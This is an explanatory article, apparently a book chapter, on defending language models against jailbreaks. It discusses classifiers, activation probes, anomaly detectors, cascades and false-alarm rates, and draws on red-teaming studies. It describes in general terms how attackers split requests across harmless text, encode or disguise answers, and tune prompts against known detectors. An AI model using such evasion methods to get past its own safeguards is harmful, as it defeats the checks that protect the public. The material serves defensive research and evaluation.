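In the study's best-known result, red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a usable product. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. To win the full amount, a participant had to use one strategy to get ten forbidden questions answered, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports met this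 standard for all ten questions. When the graders required the same detail as the unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

Even the partial successes probably look better than they were. The grading program gave points for expected details in an answer, and the most successful participants often earned them by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or getting the model to write a very long answer.

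Sharma and colleagues also estimated what such partial success would be worth to someone following a long procedure. They assumed that at each step the attacker has a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer, which leads to success 95% of the time, and otherwise gets half the detail and succeeds 50% of the time. The chance of completing one step is then

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. Over ten steps, the attacker's chance of completing them all is $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%, against 60% without the safeguard. For fifty steps, the researchers put the reduction at roughly 100,000-fold. The model is useful for showing why partial answers are worth much less than complete ones, but its large numbers depend on the assumption that the attacker gets one try at each step. A real attacker who notices that something has gone wrong can ask again,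 as the researchers acknowledge.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals and the 23.7% increase in compute come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with automatically generated attacks, some of which used techniques absent from the training data. Its classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This is encouraging evidence that training on content carries over to novel techniques, although nobody revised the attacks after they failed.

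The classifiers also affected chemists more than the small average rise in refusals suggests. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 26%, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. In a sample of ordinary users' conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% that the model itself would have answered. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the small ones probably lacked the chemistry knowledge to classify harmless technical questions correctly.

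In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions, and another had a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

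The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered them and closed the gaps those accounts found. The methods that worked included encoding the answer and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words. Anthropic had trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up such codes, but some evidently got past it.

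### What each classifier couldn't see

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attributed the remaining weakness to the two classifiers working separately. Anthropic's further testing had found two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, spreads them through a longer text and has the model put them together, so the input classifier finds nothing that looks like a forbidden request. In the other, the model gives its answer in terms that only the prompt explains, so the answer looks harmless to the output classifier. When an attacker combines the two, each classifier has only half of the evidence.

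The newspaper's crossword bot would have the same problem. If a reader gets it to present the solution as a shopping list, a filter that reads only the reply can't distinguish it from an ordinary shopping list. Making that filter larger or training it on more examples won't help much, because the reply doesn't contain the information needed to identify the solution. Many disguised answers are easier to detect. A standard encoding, for example, means the same thing whatever the prompt said, so a good enough output classifier can learn to read it.

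The ban on codes was meant to cover this gap, but it depends on the input classifier recognising when a prompt sets up a code. An attacker who can scatter a request through harmless text can also scatter the instructions that set up the code.

### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier judges the model's answer together with the prompt that produced it. Cunningham and colleagues tested one that starts by reading the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, while the model writes, it reads the answer a few tokens at a time, along with the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. The system saves its calculations on the prompt so it doesn't have to repeat them for each new batch of tokens. The researchers used their input classifier for this job without any special training.

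This should work because the model has to decode the hidden request before it can answer, so the text it receives must contain the information needed to do that. An exchange classifier receives the same text. If the prompt defines certain groceries as code for certain words, the classifier has that definition when it processes the shopping list. Scattered requests also become easier to spot, because the model often begins its answer by reassembling the pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found that the result tends to look like the ciphers that their input classifiers could already block.

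Context doesn't help, however, if the puzzle is too hard for a classifier smaller than the model, or if the attacker splits the work between separate conversations. The attacker also writes the prompt, so a classifier that reads the prompt can encounter text designed to mislead it. Wang, Hughes and colleagues broke several of their own classifiers with such text placed in the model's answers.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with the older pair by paying red-teamers to attack both. Each red-teamer tried to get eight forbidden questions answered. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered, and as universal if it got all eight answered, in each case with at least half the detail given by an unguarded model.

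| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost of the classifiers | 100% | 150% |
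| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Anthropic summarised this by saying that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The ratio is right, but it rests on only fifteen vulnerabilities. Suppose the two systems were in fact equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of all the queries, so each vulnerability had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that no more than two of the fifteen would do so is

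$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx0.25$$

A difference this large would therefore appear by luck about one time in four. The calculation also treats the vulnerabilities as independent. Red-teamers may well have tried variations on the same idea, which would make the evidence even weaker. The 100-hour figure is the finder's own estimate for a single jailbreak.

The comparison also changed more than one thing at once. The two systems guarded different models, but Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determine how robust a system is. Given that finding, it matters more that the exchange classifier was larger than the output classifier it replaced. Sharma and colleagues had shown that larger classifiers catch more attacks, so some of the improvement may come from size rather than context.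 Running the same classifier on answers alone and on whole exchanges would separate the two effects.

The exchange classifier also refused about half as much real traffic as the older pair, so its advantage didn't come from blocking more. Two later systems that also judged whole exchanges had rates at least as low over another 767,000 queries, which makes luck a less plausible explanation. However, the researchers had changed some of the questions and rewards by then. Together with the argument about missing information, these results make it likely that reading both sides helps, though how much is still uncertain.

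The 50% increase in computation is relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they guard. It comes from running a larger classifier on every answer. Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the computation by using a lighter check to select which exchanges needed the full one.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, to measure how much a disguise worsens the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of the questions right when they were asked normally. Under two jailbreak techniques that scattered the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first technique removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

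Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They wanted to know whether jailbroken answers are any good. This is hard to check for a subject like bomb-making, so they trained models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals. All the jailbreaks they tried on the mathematics models worked, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%.

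A heavy loss of this kind may help the filter as well as hinder the attacker. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their output classifiers did better on attacks that used unfamiliar techniques, and suggested this was partly because the techniques damaged the answers enough to make them look suspicious.

It would nevertheless be a mistake to average the losses and treat the result as protection. An attacker doesn't pick a technique at random. If $S$ is the set of techniques that get past the filter and $a_j$ is the model's accuracy under technique $j$, the accuracy available to the attacker is

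$$A=\max_{j\in S}a_j$$

The average score for the two techniques above is about 41%, but an attacker can choose the one that gives 49%. Suppose people discover eight more, and the model scores 24% with seven of them and 70% with the eighth. The average falls to 32%, as if jailbreaks had become less useful, but the attacker's score rises to 70%. Finding more techniques can raise $A$ but never lower it, and if someone shares the best one, everyone can use it. This is why the gap between 32.3% and 49% worried Cunningham and colleagues more than the size of either loss. If two techniques with similar aims can differ so much, somebody can probably find another that reduces the model's performance less.

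More recent results suggest that this has already happened. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions, and found that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks when it had the most time to think. The study also points to one attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that gets past deployed safeguards with no meaningful loss. The researchers tested only Claude models and used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, so the size of the loss could differ elsewhere. They expect the same trend in other models.

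They conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the loss in a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to release. A developer who wants to count a jailbroken model's poor answers as protection would have to measure the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The 2025 scores for Opus 4 can't replace that measurement for a newer model.

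## Reading the model's internal activity

An exchange classifier reads all the text, but it may be too small to decode a disguised request that the guarded model can decode. Developers can address this by reading the guarded model's internal activity while it works. A model that has decoded the request must hold the result somewhere in its internal calculations, and a very small extra program may be able to find it there.

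### What activations are

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, taking the earlier text into account. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), early layers capture local patterns such as grammar, while deeper ones capture meaning.

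Suppose a reader asks a newspaper's chatbot for the crossword solution but hides the request inside a riddle. The riddle shares few words with a plain request, so the two look different in the model's early layers. But the chatbot has to solve the riddle before it can answer, so the two may look much alike by the deeper layers.

This argument shows only that the information is present. It might be spread across the activations in a way that a simple program can't read, and a model could work out what a request means without representing it as harmful. Kadali and Papalexakis looked for traces of jailbreaks in eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produced different patterns, and that the difference was clearer in some layers than in others. They then made a version of Llama without its safety training skip the layers with the strongest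 traces. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. They warn, though, that a layer where the two groups are easy to separate isn't necessarily where the jailbreak takes effect.

### A weighted sum

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, which is about as simple as a classifier can be. Let $\psi_t$ be the list of activations at token $t$, with the lists from all the layers joined end to end. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and converts the total to a probability that the exchange is harmful:

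$$z_t=W^\top\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 3 gives about 95% and −3 gives about 5%. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant. The probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can't decode a riddle itself and depends on the guarded model having decoded it.

Like Anthropic's output classifier, the probe scores every token but learns from one label for the whole exchange. This is difficult because a single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, and a harmful exchange often opens with innocent text.

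### Averaging out the spikes

To deal with odd tokens, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

They used 16 tokens. The invented example below uses four.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer, raw score | −3 | −3 | 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Harmless answer, average of last four | | | | −1 | −1 | −1 |
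| Harmful answer, raw score | −3 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful answer, average of last four | | | | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose the system stops an answer when the probability passes 90%. Without averaging, it would stop the harmless answer at the third token, where a score of 5 means 99%. With averaging, that answer never gets above 27%. The harmful answer reaches 73% at the fourth token and 95% at the fifth, so the system still stops it, but two tokens later than it would on raw scores. A longer window would remove more spikes, but it would also delay the alarm further and dilute the scores of short harmful passages. In the study, performance improved as the window grew to about 16 tokens and then declined. Once the probe is in use, a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens replaces the fixed window, because it needs to store only one number.

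### Sparing a harmless opening

Imagine two exchanges that begin with the same paragraph of school chemistry. One stays harmless, while the other goes on to forbidden instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph up in one case and down in the other, until it settled at 50%, although nothing in the paragraph is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token its own weight in the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

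$$\mathcal L=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\,\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The label $y$ and the penalty $\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}$ work as they did for the output classifier. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and most of the total goes to the tokens with the highest scores. The setting $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are on those tokens, and the researchers set it to 1.

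A harmful exchange might have averaged scores of −4, −4, 0 and 4, where the first two come from its innocent opening (these numbers are also invented).

| Averaged score | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty if the exchange is harmful | 4.02 | 4.02 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Weight | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.981 |

If all four tokens counted equally, the loss would be 2.19, and 92% of it would come from the opening, where the probe was right. With the weights, the loss is 0.03, which puts almost no pressure on the probe to change those early scores. Scoring every token as harmless would not keep the loss low, because the weights are relative. If all four scores were −4, each token would get a quarter of the weight and the loss would be 4.02.

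If an exchange with the original four scores were harmless, the high score at the end would be a false alarm, and it would get nearly all the weight. The loss would be 3.96, compared with 1.19 with equal weights. This heavy penalty discourages brief false alarms, as training on the highest score so far did for Anthropic's output classifiers. But with that older method, a probe learns only from the single highest-scoring token, and the weighted version did better in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison.

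### Cost and results

A probe costs almost nothing to run, because the guarded model has already calculated the activations. In the researchers' example, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations in each, and the probe needs one multiplication and one addition for every activation:

$$2\times46\times4096\approx377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

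Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included nothing these red-teamers wrote. The threshold was set so that the probe flagged 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. When the probe read all of the model's layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. The rate rose when it read fewer. The all-layer probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers built for the same job and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

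The 1.4% may be an underestimate, as the researchers acknowledge. They judged the harmfulness of the complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even if the user would already have seen the important part. The attacks were a fixed collection, so nobody could revise them after the probe caught them. The attackers were new to the probe, but their techniques may not have been.

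The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so chemists could again face more false alarms than other users. In Anthropic's later production system, the probe selects exchanges for a text classifier to check and doesn't block anything by itself.

### Detectors that look for the disguise

That probe learned from examples labelled as harmful or harmless. Three other designs from 2026 are closer to anomaly detection, because they flag prompts that the model processes unusually.

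In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate a request's goal from its framing, or how it presents that goal. A doctor who mentions a 90% survival rate and one who mentions a 10% death rate give the same information in different framings. The researchers used a language model to write prompts that pair the same goal with different framings and the same framing with different goals. They then trained a small network to turn the guarded model's activations into two shorter lists of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Prompts with the same goal should get similar goal lists, and likewise for framing. The detector uses only the framing list. It learns what is normal from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose framing is more unusual than that of 95% of them.

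Farzam and colleagues argue that, because the detector leaves the goal out, it can handle harmful goals absent from its training. Their measurements make this less certain. In Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, but the goal explained 18%, so the two were far from cleanly separated. The main test also drew its harmful prompts from the collection the researchers had built to train the network, so it is weak evidence about novel techniques. A detector of odd framings will also have trouble with the novelist, whose purpose is harmless but whose framing may be very odd.

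Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, track a prompt's activations through the model's layers. They use 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts as references, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, they rank all 1,600 references from nearest to farthest by comparing their activations with those at the new prompt's last token, then record the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. To simplify, suppose there are three layers and only the nearest harmless reference counts. An ordinary prompt might give ranks of 1, 2 and 1. A jailbreak might give 3, 60 and 2, because in the middle layers it resembles the harmful request inside it, and later it moves towards the prompts that the model answers. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags the second list. Because the method needs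 no jailbreaks for training, it might help defenders notice new techniques.

Zhang and colleagues compare detectors using AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Their method averaged 0.94 and beat seven other detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack.

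They also tested it on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to make a bomb-shaped cake. At a threshold that caught 95% of jailbreaks of one kind, it flagged only 2% of these questions. A competing method that uses a second language model as a judge caught 99% but flagged 55%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because 200 of its harmless reference examples were questions of this type, from the same collection as the test. Giving the competing methods similar examples usually reduced their false alarms, but often lowered their detection rates too.

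The test attacks and some of the harmful references also came from the same list of requests. This overlap probably matters less. When the researchers took all the harmful references from a different collection, the method did about as well on average as when they took them all from the shared list.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, measure how a prompt relates to the model's tendency to refuse. Earlier research on 13 chat models had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations. Researchers can estimate it by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones, or the reverse. Cosine similarity measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated to −1 for opposite. Derya and Sunar calculate it between the refusal direction $r_l$ and the activations $h_l^{(p)}$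 at three layers and the last five tokens:

$$F_{l,p}(x)=\cos\big(r_l,\,h_l^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

This gives a fingerprint of 15 numbers. With their choice of sign, harmless prompts came out mostly positive and openly harmful ones negative, while the jailbreaks they first studied were close to zero. From 100 prompts of each of the first two kinds, they calculate a typical fingerprint $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the fingerprints vary. The distance of a new fingerprint $f$ from either group is then

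$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

which counts a deviation as large if the group normally varies little in that respect. The detector takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the prompt if even that is too large. An openly harmful request is close to its own group and passes, so the detector leaves it to the model's own refusal.

| | Goal and framing | Path through the layers | Refusal fingerprint |
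|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Farzam and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Derya and Sunar |
| Input to the detector | Framing list from one layer | Ranks at every layer, last token | 15 similarities from three layers and five tokens |
| Jailbreaks needed for training | Yes | No | No |
| Models tested | Eight open models, 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | Four open models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Llama-3-8B |
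| Main result | 74% to 94% of prompts classified correctly | Average AUROC of 0.94 over ten kinds of attack | 58% to 100% detected, depending on which of nine kinds of attack |

The results use different measures, so they don't show which design is best. Farzam and colleagues did compare their design with JBShield, an older detector that looks for one sign of harm and one sign of a jailbreak, each at a single layer. JBShield correctly classified 59% to 75% of the same prompts.

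The fingerprint's figures are the most informative for novel techniques, because Derya and Sunar used the same detector on all nine kinds of attack without giving it examples of any. It caught every prompt from five of the nine. It caught 58% of the prompts that another language model had rewritten in fluent, natural language. JBShield caught 77% of these, but its developers had given it examples of each kind of attack in advance. The fluent prompts had fingerprints close to those of harmless ones, so a method that looks for unusual processing had little to detect. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts.

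### When the signal is form, not harm

Some researchers have tried to do without a trained classifier altogether. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, treat a middle layer as if it were the last and calculate which tokens the model would predict from there. They then measure the entropy of that prediction, meaning how uncertain it is:

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

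where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are about equally likely. Its average over a prompt was an unreliable guide to harm. Its direction of change from token to token worked better. The share of steps in the direction typical of harmful prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 on Qwen3-8B and 0.76 on Gemma-7b. The signal was strongest between about half and 85% of the way through the layers.

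When the researchers compared the harmful prompts with harmless ones written to resemble them, the average scores fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44, which is worse than chance. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the measure picks up how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful, and they present it as a way to study models rather than a finished detector. A detector that reads a model's internal activity can therefore still learn superficial features instead of meaning, just as one that reads text can, and only a test with harmless lookalikes will expose this.

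### Attackers who know the detector

Earlier research cited by Derya and Sunar shows that attackers with access to a model can shift its activations until a harmful prompt looks ordinary to a detector. A detector that measures many layers may be harder to fool, because the attacker has to make all the measurements look normal while still getting the model to answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with attackers who knew everything about the model and the detector. These attackers reduced the detection rate of four older detectors, most of which use one layer or a few, to between 0% and 28%. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which uses every layer, detected 76% of attacks on Llama2-7B and 85% on Vicuna-7B. In one series of tests on Llama2, they made the attack focus increasingly on avoiding detection. The detection rate dropped from 80% to 29%, but the share of attacks that worked on the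 model also dropped, from 62% to 21%. The share that both worked and avoided detection hardly changed, from 12% to 15%. This supports the idea that avoiding detection conflicts with getting the attack to work on the model.

However, the detector's ranks are also hard to attack because automated attacks work by calculating which small changes would help, and that calculation doesn't work on ranks. The researchers had to target three substitutes instead. If somebody finds a better substitute, which may happen, some of the method's apparent strength could disappear.

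The fingerprint doesn't have this complication, because an attacker can target it directly. Derya and Sunar built an attack on JBShield that succeeded up to 53% of the time, although JBShield's developers had reported no successes for attacks of this type. The fingerprint detected all 164 prompts from that attack, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Derya and Sunar then designed new attacks with full knowledge of the fingerprint. The best one succeeded 7% of the time and took about 13 times as many steps.

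The 13-fold increase in attack steps is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is an average over all attempts, most of which ran close to the limit of 600 steps and failed. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times the roughly 40 steps for the attack on JBShield. The low success rate is a better argument for the design.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from using several layers. Derya and Sunar point out that attackers have beaten detectors that took thousands of measurements, so taking many measurements isn't enough. They put more weight on a conflict built into the fingerprint, where changes that stop the model from refusing also move the prompt away from the harmless group. When they varied the number of layers, the fingerprint detected 98% of the prompts from the JBShield attack with one layer and 100% with three. But that attack wasn't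 designed to evade the fingerprint, so the comparison doesn't show what the extra layers add against an informed attacker.

Assuming the attacker has full knowledge is a demanding test for a company that keeps its model private, since its users can't see the activations. They can still learn from which prompts get blocked. The test also matters less for an open model, because anyone who runs the model can remove the detector.

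### A new probe for each model

Apart from Anthropic's work on Claude, these results come from open models with at most 13 billion parameters. The evidence so far doesn't show whether larger models represent disguised requests more clearly, because they understand them better, or in more complicated ways that a weighted sum can't capture. Nikolenko and colleagues caution that models trained to reason at length before answering may behave differently.

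A text classifier can guard any model, but a probe is specific to the model it was trained on. Its weights apply to particular activations, and training the model further can change what those activations represent. Another model may have a different number of them. When Anthropic moved its system to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe had to use that model's activations. Derya and Sunar chose their three layers for Llama-3-8B and would have to choose again for a model with a different number of layers.

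Refitting a detector usually takes little computing time. Farzam and colleagues needed a few hours on a single graphics processor, and the fingerprint worked with as few as 20 prompts of each kind. Checking that the refitted detector still catches attacks takes more work, and skipping the refit could be worse than having no detector. In the entropy study, harmful prompts tended to lower uncertainty in Llama and Qwen but raise it in Gemma. A detector fitted to Llama and used unchanged on Gemma would rate harmful prompts as safer than harmless ones.

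## Combining layers, and the false alarms they raise

Anthropic's activation probe used far less compute than its text classifiers but flagged more harmless science. Developers therefore combine several layers, and how they connect them determines which errors become rarer and which more common.

### Blocking and escalating

Suppose a fast filter and a careful filter each detect 95% of harmful exchanges. The fast one flags 5% of harmless exchanges, and the careful one flags 1% (all these figures are invented). Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

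One option is to let either filter block. An attack then has to get past both, which happens 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time. But harmless exchanges also have to get past both, and 5.95% of them are blocked, nearly the sum of the two false-positive rates. The other option is a cascade, in which the fast filter blocks nothing itself but sends suspicious exchanges to the careful one, so the system blocks an exchange only if both filters flag it.

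| | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 95% | 5% |
| Careful filter alone | 95% | 1% |
| Either filter can block | 99.75% | 5.95% |
| Fast filter escalates to careful filter | 90.25% | 0.05% |

The cascade blocks a hundredth as many harmless exchanges as the fast filter alone, but it catches fewer attacks than either filter would alone. The careful filter never receives the 5% of attacks that the fast one misses, so no improvement to the careful filter can raise the total above 95%. The usual remedy is to make the fast filter very sensitive, since its false alarms now use computing time rather than cause refusals. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the smaller of two text classifiers flagged the vast majority of recorded red-team attacks, and accepted that it would send about 10% of all traffic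 to the larger one.

A cascade can also escalate only the uncertain cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a two-threshold probe for Google's Gemini models. The probe alone classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies those in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost.

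This kind of cascade doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. *CT0* (2026) tested one on 2,210 requests, 210 of them harmless. The fast classifier alone, at its setting with the fewest false alarms, detected 88.0% of harmful requests and flagged 6.2% of harmless ones. When requests scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 went to a slower judge, the detection rate rose to 94.4%, but the false-positive rate rose to 14.8%. A judge that receives borderline cases can flag harmless requests that the fast classifier would have let through. The cascade also used a low threshold for the requests it didn't escalate, which may explain some of the increase. The judge alone detected 96.6% at about the same false-positive rate, so the cascade's main benefit was that the judge ran on only about a third of the requests.

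### Shared blind spots

The assumption of independent errors does a lot of work in these calculations. Take two filters, A and B, that each miss 10% of attacks, and let either one block. The share of attacks that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses})$$

Out of 1,000 attacks, A misses 100. The result depends on how many of those 100 B also misses.

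| Overlap | Of A's 100 misses, B also misses | Share of all attacks that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 1% |
| Half of A's misses shared | 50 | 5% |
| Identical errors | 100 | 10% |

B misses 10% of all attacks in every row, so the operator can't tell which row applies by testing each filter separately. Somebody has to run both filters on the same attacks and count the ones that neither catches.

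A novel technique tends to make the errors coincide. Suppose 90% of attacks use familiar techniques, and each filter misses 2% of those. The other 10% use a new technique that each filter misses 82% of the time. Each filter still misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the share that gets past both is

$$0.9\times0.02^2+0.1\times0.82^2\approx6.8\%$$

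and not 1%. Nearly all of those attacks use the new technique, and an attacker who uses nothing else gets past both filters 67% of the time. The technique is hard for both filters for the same reason, perhaps because their training data omitted it or because neither can decode it.

Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) suggest how large the overlap can be. OpenAI tested its filters on deliberately difficult cases and reported detection rates for prompts, for answers, and overall.

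| | Prompts | Answers | Overall if errors were independent | Overall as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the overall rate. If it used the same cases throughout and counted a case as caught when either check flagged it, checking prompts caught about half of the biology cases that the check on answers missed, but only about 4% of the cybersecurity cases. The two checks' errors in cybersecurity would then be almost identical.

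Developers can try to make layers fail for different reasons. OpenAI keeps the training that teaches its models to refuse dangerous biology requests separate from its classifiers, and says it does this to "decorrelate our safeguards". Cunningham and colleagues combined a text classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. When they compared how pairs of classifiers ranked the same red-team exchanges by suspiciousness, the probe and a text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did. All the classifiers had learned from the same kind of training data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's access to the activations.

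Combining the scores of the probe and the larger text classifier also stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test attacks, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. They found that these two generally disagree more than two text classifiers do, but this doesn't establish how often both would miss a technique that neither had encountered.

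Layers can also fail together because of bugs in the software around them. While developing and red-teaming their systems, Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs could act as jailbreaks. If a bug stops an exchange from reaching the classifiers, using different kinds of classifiers doesn't help.

### Ten thousand false flags

Jailbreak filters have the same base-rate problem as network monitors, whose false alarms can far outnumber true alarms. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance.

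Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged exchange is really harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{95}{95+10{,}000}\approx0.9\%$$

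A perfect detection rate would hardly change this, since 100 true flags among 10,100 is still 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise the share of correct flags to about 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

A cascade makes this more achievable. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, sets out the calculation in terms of odds. Each check multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. Suppose a second check examines only the flagged exchanges, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The odds become

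$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times\frac{0.95}{0.001}\times\frac{0.95}{0.01}\approx0.9$$

or about 90 true flags to 100 false ones.

Independence also matters for false alarms. The harmless exchanges that reach the second check are the ones that already look suspicious, such as a chemist's questions about toxic compounds. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake half of the time, about 5,050 false flags remain and fewer than 2% of flags are right. If the two checks make all the same errors, the second removes no false flags and only adds delay. *Agentic Security* warns that shared errors are likely when both checks use the same model family with different prompts.

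### What a flag can justify

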